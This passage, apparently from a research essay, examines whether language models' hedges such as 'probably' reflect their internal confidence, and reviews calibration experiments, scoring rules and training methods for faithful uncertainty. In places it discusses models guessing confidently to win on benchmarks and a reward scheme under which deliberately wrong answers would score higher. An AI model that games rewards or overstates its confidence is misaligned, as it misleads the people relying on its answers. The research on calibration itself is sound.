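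That conclusion is too strong. Even without reasoning, the ratings had an AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions, so they contained some information about which answers were correct. Gemma 3 also rated its answers fairly accurately without writing out any alternatives. The improvement from reasoning may not hold among questions that are similarly difficult. The factual questions came from three sources, including the fairly easy TriviaQA and the very hard SimpleQA, and a model can raise its AUROC by stating lower confidence on the hard set as a whole. When Zeng and colleagues tested the same model on SimpleQA alone, its AUROC was only 0.61.

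Podolak and Verma also had GPT-4o-mini read the reasoning and predict the model's answer. They used the entropy of its predictions as an outsider's measure of the model's uncertainty. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this measure had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for the model's own ratings. By Song and colleagues' definition, that is evidence against privileged access, since someone who could read the reasoning would be almost as good at spotting errors. But the correlation between the two measures was only 0.57, so they shared about a third of their variance (0.57² ≈ 0.32). Something other than the alternatives in the text may therefore have influenced the model's ratings.

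The experiment also leaves open how the uncertainty got into the reasoning. In one example, the model reasons that the Fitzwilliam Museum is probably in Cambridge, considers Oxford, rules it out, and adds that it is "pretty confident". An outsider can learn how uncertain the model is from such remarks only if they reflect its uncertainty, which is the question at issue. If they do, something connected the model's uncertainty to its wording before it gave a rating. The hedges weren't purely spontaneous, though, because the model was prompted to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned.

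*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) also suggests that models can have uncertainty before they write it down. Probes on a forecasting model's activations found a confidence signal that was better calibrated than the model's stated probability and was already present at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. The study attributes the model's overconfidence more to poor self-report than to a lack of self-knowledge. "Self-knowledge" may be too generous, since a probe can combine information that the model itself never combines.

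### What failing these tests means for hedges

The experiments on temperature, injected concepts and learned preferences test self-reports. They help to judge an answer to "How sure are you?" or a remark like "I'm not sure, because my sources disagree", but a model could do badly on all of them and still write "probably" when it is uncertain. The experiments on the spread of a model's answers, on conflicts between learned facts and the prompt, and on the hedges in written reasoning are more relevant to hedges like this, because they concern how strongly a model favors one answer over another. None of them tested the hedges that models write unasked.

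On the report view, a hedge is good testimony only if the speaker can detect how confident it is. If an outsider could estimate a model's confidence from the same text as well as the model can, the model doesn't meet that condition, and its "I'm not sure" deserves no special trust as an introspective report. The clearest successes are Binder's, which needed special training and covered short answers, and Lindsey's, which concerned artificial changes and occurred in about a fifth of trials. Neither shows that models can detect their confidence in a factual claim. Most of the tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so a newer model might do better, but someone would have to show this before readers could treat its hedges as testimony.

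The same failures don't count against the expression view, which requires only that the model's uncertainty affect its wording. That could happen even if the model can't distinguish an injected concept from a strange prompt or identify its own sampling temperature. Evidence that uncertainty doesn't affect wording would count against the view.

Researchers could look for such evidence by adapting Singh and colleagues' control. They could train a classifier to predict from a question's text whether a model will hedge its answer unprompted, then add the model's sampling consistency as an input. If the predictions didn't improve, the hedges would depend on the question alone, as in the learned-manner view. If they did, the researchers could repeat the test with the sampling consistency of a copy trained from different random values, as in the grammar experiment. If the hedges followed the model's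 own consistency more closely than the copy's, they would contain information about that particular model, whether or not the model had introspected.

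## Whether training can make hedges reflect uncertainty

Developers who want to train better hedges first have to decide whether a hedge should match the model's internal confidence or its accuracy. Suppose a model gives 1586 in 90% of its repeated answers about the town's founding date, but founding dates it gives that consistently are right only 60% of the time. Readers typically take "almost certain" to mean 95% and "probably" to mean 70%. "Almost certainly 1586" is therefore closer to the model's 90% internal confidence, while "probably 1586" is closer to its 60% accuracy.

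Yona and colleagues (2026) call errors that a model makes with real confidence "honest mistakes", and think that only more knowledge can fix them. On that view, the model is right to say "almost certainly". But "probably" is more useful to a reader deciding whether to look up the date, and a developer with the correct answers can train the model to say it.

The two targets may also conflict less than they seem to. A model that has learned that its answers about towns are often wrong might have a credence of 0.6 that the date is 1586 and still answer 1586 nine times out of ten, just as a historian would keep giving her best guess. "Probably" would then match both the truth and the model's credence, and it would be unfaithful only by the measure based on repeated answers.

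Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence. OpenAI's Model Spec asks models to express uncertainty in ordinary language when that uncertainty should affect what the user does, and to give percentages only on request. The Model Spec ranks responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

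### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Much of training and testing rewards guessing rather than expressing uncertainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students who guess in exams. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On those benchmarks, a model that admits ignorance will rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

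This argument explains why models rarely decline to answer, but it explains less well why they rarely hedge, because an automatic check that accepts "1586" also accepts "probably 1586".

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake). If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. With an 80% chance, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer.

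### Rewarding an honest probability

Such penalties teach a model when to answer, but teaching it to express degrees of confidence requires a reward that depends on the confidence it states. The Brier score is the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. It is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best average score by stating its true chance of being right. The table shows the penalties for a model that is right 60% of the time.

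| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

In general, if the chance of being right is *p* and the model states *q*, the average penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The stated confidence affects only the first term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. The gap must be squared because, if the penalty were the plain gap, this model would lose 0.48 on average by honestly stating 60% and only 0.40 by stating 100%.

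A model trained on the Brier score alone could do well by giving answers it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines the Brier score with a reward for accuracy. The model gets one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. A model that has a 60% chance of being right and states 60% then earns 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated at 0% earns 0.

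*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the choice of scoring rule matters because the logarithmic score, though also proper, has penalties with no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier penalty, the honest model would earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, so it would score higher by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

Damani and colleagues' reward is closely related to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that answers only when its stated confidence reaches the threshold. If the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the points are scaled to keep the penalties small, the model's average score across all thresholds is proportional to Damani and colleagues' reward.

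### A score at the end or a marker along the way

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared two signals that a model can learn through reinforcement learning. One version of the model learned to state a confidence score after its answer, with a reward equivalent to Damani and colleagues'. The other learned to write an uncertainty marker during its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. Each version was instructed to give its signal, so neither signal was a spontaneous hedge.

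Training the score reduced ECE on factual questions from 0.38 to 0.05. Before training, 89% of the model's wrong answers had a confidence above 70%, and afterwards only 4% did. Accuracy barely changed, rising from 34.5% to 35.8%. Lower confidence on every answer would explain only part of the improvement. A model that always stated 36% would have had a Brier score of 0.23, and the trained model's was 0.17, so its confidence must have varied with whether it was right.

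The reward for the marker was 5 points for a right answer without it, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it, and −2 for a wrong answer without it. OpenAI's ranking puts these outcomes in the same order, but here the model can't decline to answer. If *p* is the chance of being right, leaving out the marker earns 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average and including it earns 3.5*p*. The model should therefore include the marker whenever its chance of being right is below about 57%.

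Training raised the share of wrong answers that carried a marker from 38% to 59% across six sets of questions. Accuracy also rose from 18% to 29%, but part of that gain probably came from better formatting, since the share of responses that ended with a proper answer line rose from 59% to nearly 100%. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues used a probe to decide which markers to act on. The answers they flagged this way were wrong 80% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest.

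Training the score changed the model's predictions almost only at the score's digits, and the overall arrangement of its activations there stayed nearly the same in every layer. Before training, the model had favored high digits for both right and wrong answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model already had a weak confidence signal, and that training made this signal influence the number it chose. Training the marker also changed the predictions for nearby words, and the activations moved further from the original model's in the later layers, as if the model had to build a new state.

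The first conclusion fits Miao and Ungar's finding that a model can have information about its accuracy without using it when it states its confidence. But a measure of overall arrangement could miss a small new feature. The existing signal might also reflect how hard the question looked instead of the model's confidence in its answer.

### Training towards the truth with repeated answers

CogAlign, the method in Li, He and colleagues' *From Sampling to Cognition* (2026), trains a model's stated confidence to match a target based on its repeated answers. The usual target is sampling accuracy, the share of repeated answers that are correct. Li and colleagues think this is too coarse, so their target also accounts for how varied the wrong answers are and how often the model declines to answer. Suppose a model gives the right date four times out of ten for each of two towns. Its six wrong answers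 are all the same for one town and all different for the other. Sampling accuracy is 0.4 in both cases, but only the repeated wrong answer suggests that the model has a firm false belief.

This method samples repeated answers and uses the share that are correct as the training target. If a model gives one date 90% of the time, the target is 0.9 when that date is right and at most 0.1 when it is wrong. If the date is right for 60% of such questions and the model can't tell which ones, the average target is at most 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, so the model should learn to say "probably". Li and colleagues report better calibration on six sets of questions, some outside the training domain, with no loss of accuracy.

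A developer can also correct the hedges after the model has answered. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate how confident an answer sounds, adjust that estimate using a record of right and wrong answers, and have a language model rewrite the answer with a phrase that fits the adjusted estimate. This reduced calibration error by up to 58% on the kinds of question used to fit the adjustment. The hedges can then better match how often the answers are right, even though the model that answered the question is unchanged.

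### Prompting for faithful hedges

Other methods are meant to match hedges to the model's own confidence. The easiest is to change the prompt. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write system prompts that describe the assistant as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and give examples of hedging phrases. They also tried prompts with the hedging examples but no mention of self-awareness. The table shows faithfulness scores (cMFG) on PopQA with the prompts that GPT-4o wrote.

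| Model | Simple request to hedge | Hedging examples only | Full MetaFaith prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

In three of the four models, most of the gain came from the hedging examples. The description of self-awareness added a little more, but this doesn't show that the models examined themselves. A model can score 0.75 by giving every answer about even odds of being right, so the scores could have risen largely because the models hedged more. People preferred the MetaFaith answers to those prompted by the simple request 83% of the time, but they were judging how reliable and helpful the answers seemed, not whether they matched the model's confidence.

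The same study tested whether methods for matching confidence to the truth also make hedges more faithful. Two of the three methods lowered faithfulness sharply, to between 0.10 and 0.29, and the third changed it by less than 0.1. This suggests that matching confidence to the truth can conflict with hedging faithfully, but the lowest scores are hard to interpret. If a model's confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1, no choice of words could bring the score below 0.25, so something other than bad hedging must have contributed to the scores below that.

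### Fine-tuning on the model's own answers

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, changed the model itself. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, needs no correct answers:

1. The model answers each of 5,654 PopQA questions ten times.
2. For each answer, the researchers calculate the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
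3. They convert this share into a phrase, such as "possible" for 40% to 55%, "likely" for 55% to 70% and "certain" for more than 90%.
4. A second model works the phrase into the answer, or a template adds it at the end.
5. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the hedged answers.

They then tested the models with a prompt that did not ask for hedges, so the models produced these learned hedges spontaneously.

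| Model | Before, plain prompt | Before, asked to hedge | After, hedge worked in | After, hedge at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

OLMo 2 13B's score of 0.78 is only just above what a model can get by using the same hedge for every answer, but its phrases ranged from "impossible" to "certain". Shuffling these phrases at random among its answers would lower the score to about 0.63, taking each phrase to mean the middle of its range. The hedges must therefore have followed the model's confidence to some extent.

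OLMo 2 13B also scored 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA, without training on either. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points across the three sets.

However, the hedges are often unhelpful. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model answered that it was "unlikely" to have been Bryan Elsley. The procedure labels a name "impossible" if it appears in only one of ten answers, because none of the other nine support it. About 54% of the tuned model's answers on PopQA were called "impossible" or "almost impossible". These labels may accurately reflect how unlikely the model is to give a name, but a person would say "I don't know" or "my best guess is".

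Working the hedge into the sentence gave better results than adding it at the end, even though a hedge at the end comes after the model has an answer to judge. Eikema and colleagues suggest that the more natural wording is easier to learn. It may also help that the hedge comes first in their examples, so it can influence the answer. After writing "It is almost impossible that", the model can make the hedge match its confidence by choosing a name it rarely gives.

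### Rewarding a model for judging itself

Several of the MetaFaith researchers later used reinforcement learning to train models to put a confidence score after every sentence (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*). The model writes several responses to each question, and the researchers measure its confidence in each sentence by how well the responses agree. A response gets a higher reward if its scores match that confidence, and also if it is correct, calibrated and in the right format.

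The new element is that the model also predicts how faithful its own scores are. If *F* is the share of sentences with a suitable score and *P* is the model's prediction of that share, the accuracy of the prediction is:

Z = 1 − (P − F)²

When a response is more faithful than average, the training multiplies its advantage in faithfulness by 1 + *Z*. For example, if 90% of the scores are suitable and the model predicts 40%, *Z* is 0.75 and the multiplier is 1.75. A perfect prediction gives a multiplier of 2. Among faithful responses, the model therefore learns most from those it judged correctly.

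The models trained on only 2,000 PopQA questions. The table shows results averaged over ten question sets, which also covered mathematics, science and common sense. The faithfulness score is a revised version of cMFG.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Qwen3 8B faithfulness | Qwen3 8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
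| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| With self-judgment | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| With self-judgment, scores turned into hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, even with MetaFaith prompts. The gains over the original models are less certain than those over ordinary reinforcement learning. The original Llama model's ten scores are identical to those in the MetaFaith study, which used the older measure and the best of several prompts for each set of questions.

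Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the hedges in the last row. Liu and colleagues gave it each of the trained model's responses with the scores, and it rewrote the sentences with suitable phrases. A user of the whole system would see hedges that reflect the trained model's uncertainty, but that model had learned only to state numbers. The result doesn't show whether its own unprompted hedges, such as "probably", would improve.

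### Whether training only teaches which topics call for hedges

For confidence scores, there is some reason to worry that all these methods merely teach a model to hedge about obscure films and small towns. In a related test by Guo and colleagues, accuracy without looking anything up was 5.6% on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, and 54.8% on TriviaQA. A model could therefore improve its calibration by recognizing the style of a hard set of questions.

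It also fits what happened to Qwen3 8B under ordinary reinforcement learning. Faithfulness rose from 0.53 to 0.75 on PopQA, the source of the training questions, but fell from 0.54 to 0.20 on HaluEval, which tests whether models can spot invented claims. Faithfulness fell on five of the other eight sets as well. Whatever the model learned about its confidence on PopQA helped little on most of the other sets.

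With the reward for self-judgment, the same model scored at least 0.82 on all ten sets, including one of competition mathematics problems. Training on mathematical word problems instead of PopQA gave an average of 0.81. These results answer the simplest form of the objection, because a list of obscure subjects learned from PopQA would not help with algebra. They don't rule out that the model uses a more general cue, such as how difficult a question looks, which could carry over from films to algebra.

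Differences in hedging between answers to the same question are harder to explain by topic or apparent difficulty, because both are identical. When Eikema and colleagues repeatedly asked their tuned model who directed *Anything Else*, it usually said that Woody Allen was "very likely" or "quite likely" the director. Once, it named Hartman Genus instead and called that "almost impossible". The model had learned to pair stronger phrases with names it often gave. But this is one example, and a name as strange as Hartman Genus may look unlikely to any reader. A better test would compare hedges on equally plausible names across many questions.

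Another test would change what the model knows after it has learned to hedge. Researchers could take a tuned model that says a town was "possibly" founded in 1586 and train it further on unhedged documents that all give that date. They would mix in hedged answers about other towns so that the model did not stop hedging altogether. If it started to give 1586 every time but still wrote "possibly", it would have learned to hedge about that town regardless of its confidence. If it switched to "almost certainly" for that town alone, its hedge would reflect its confidence.
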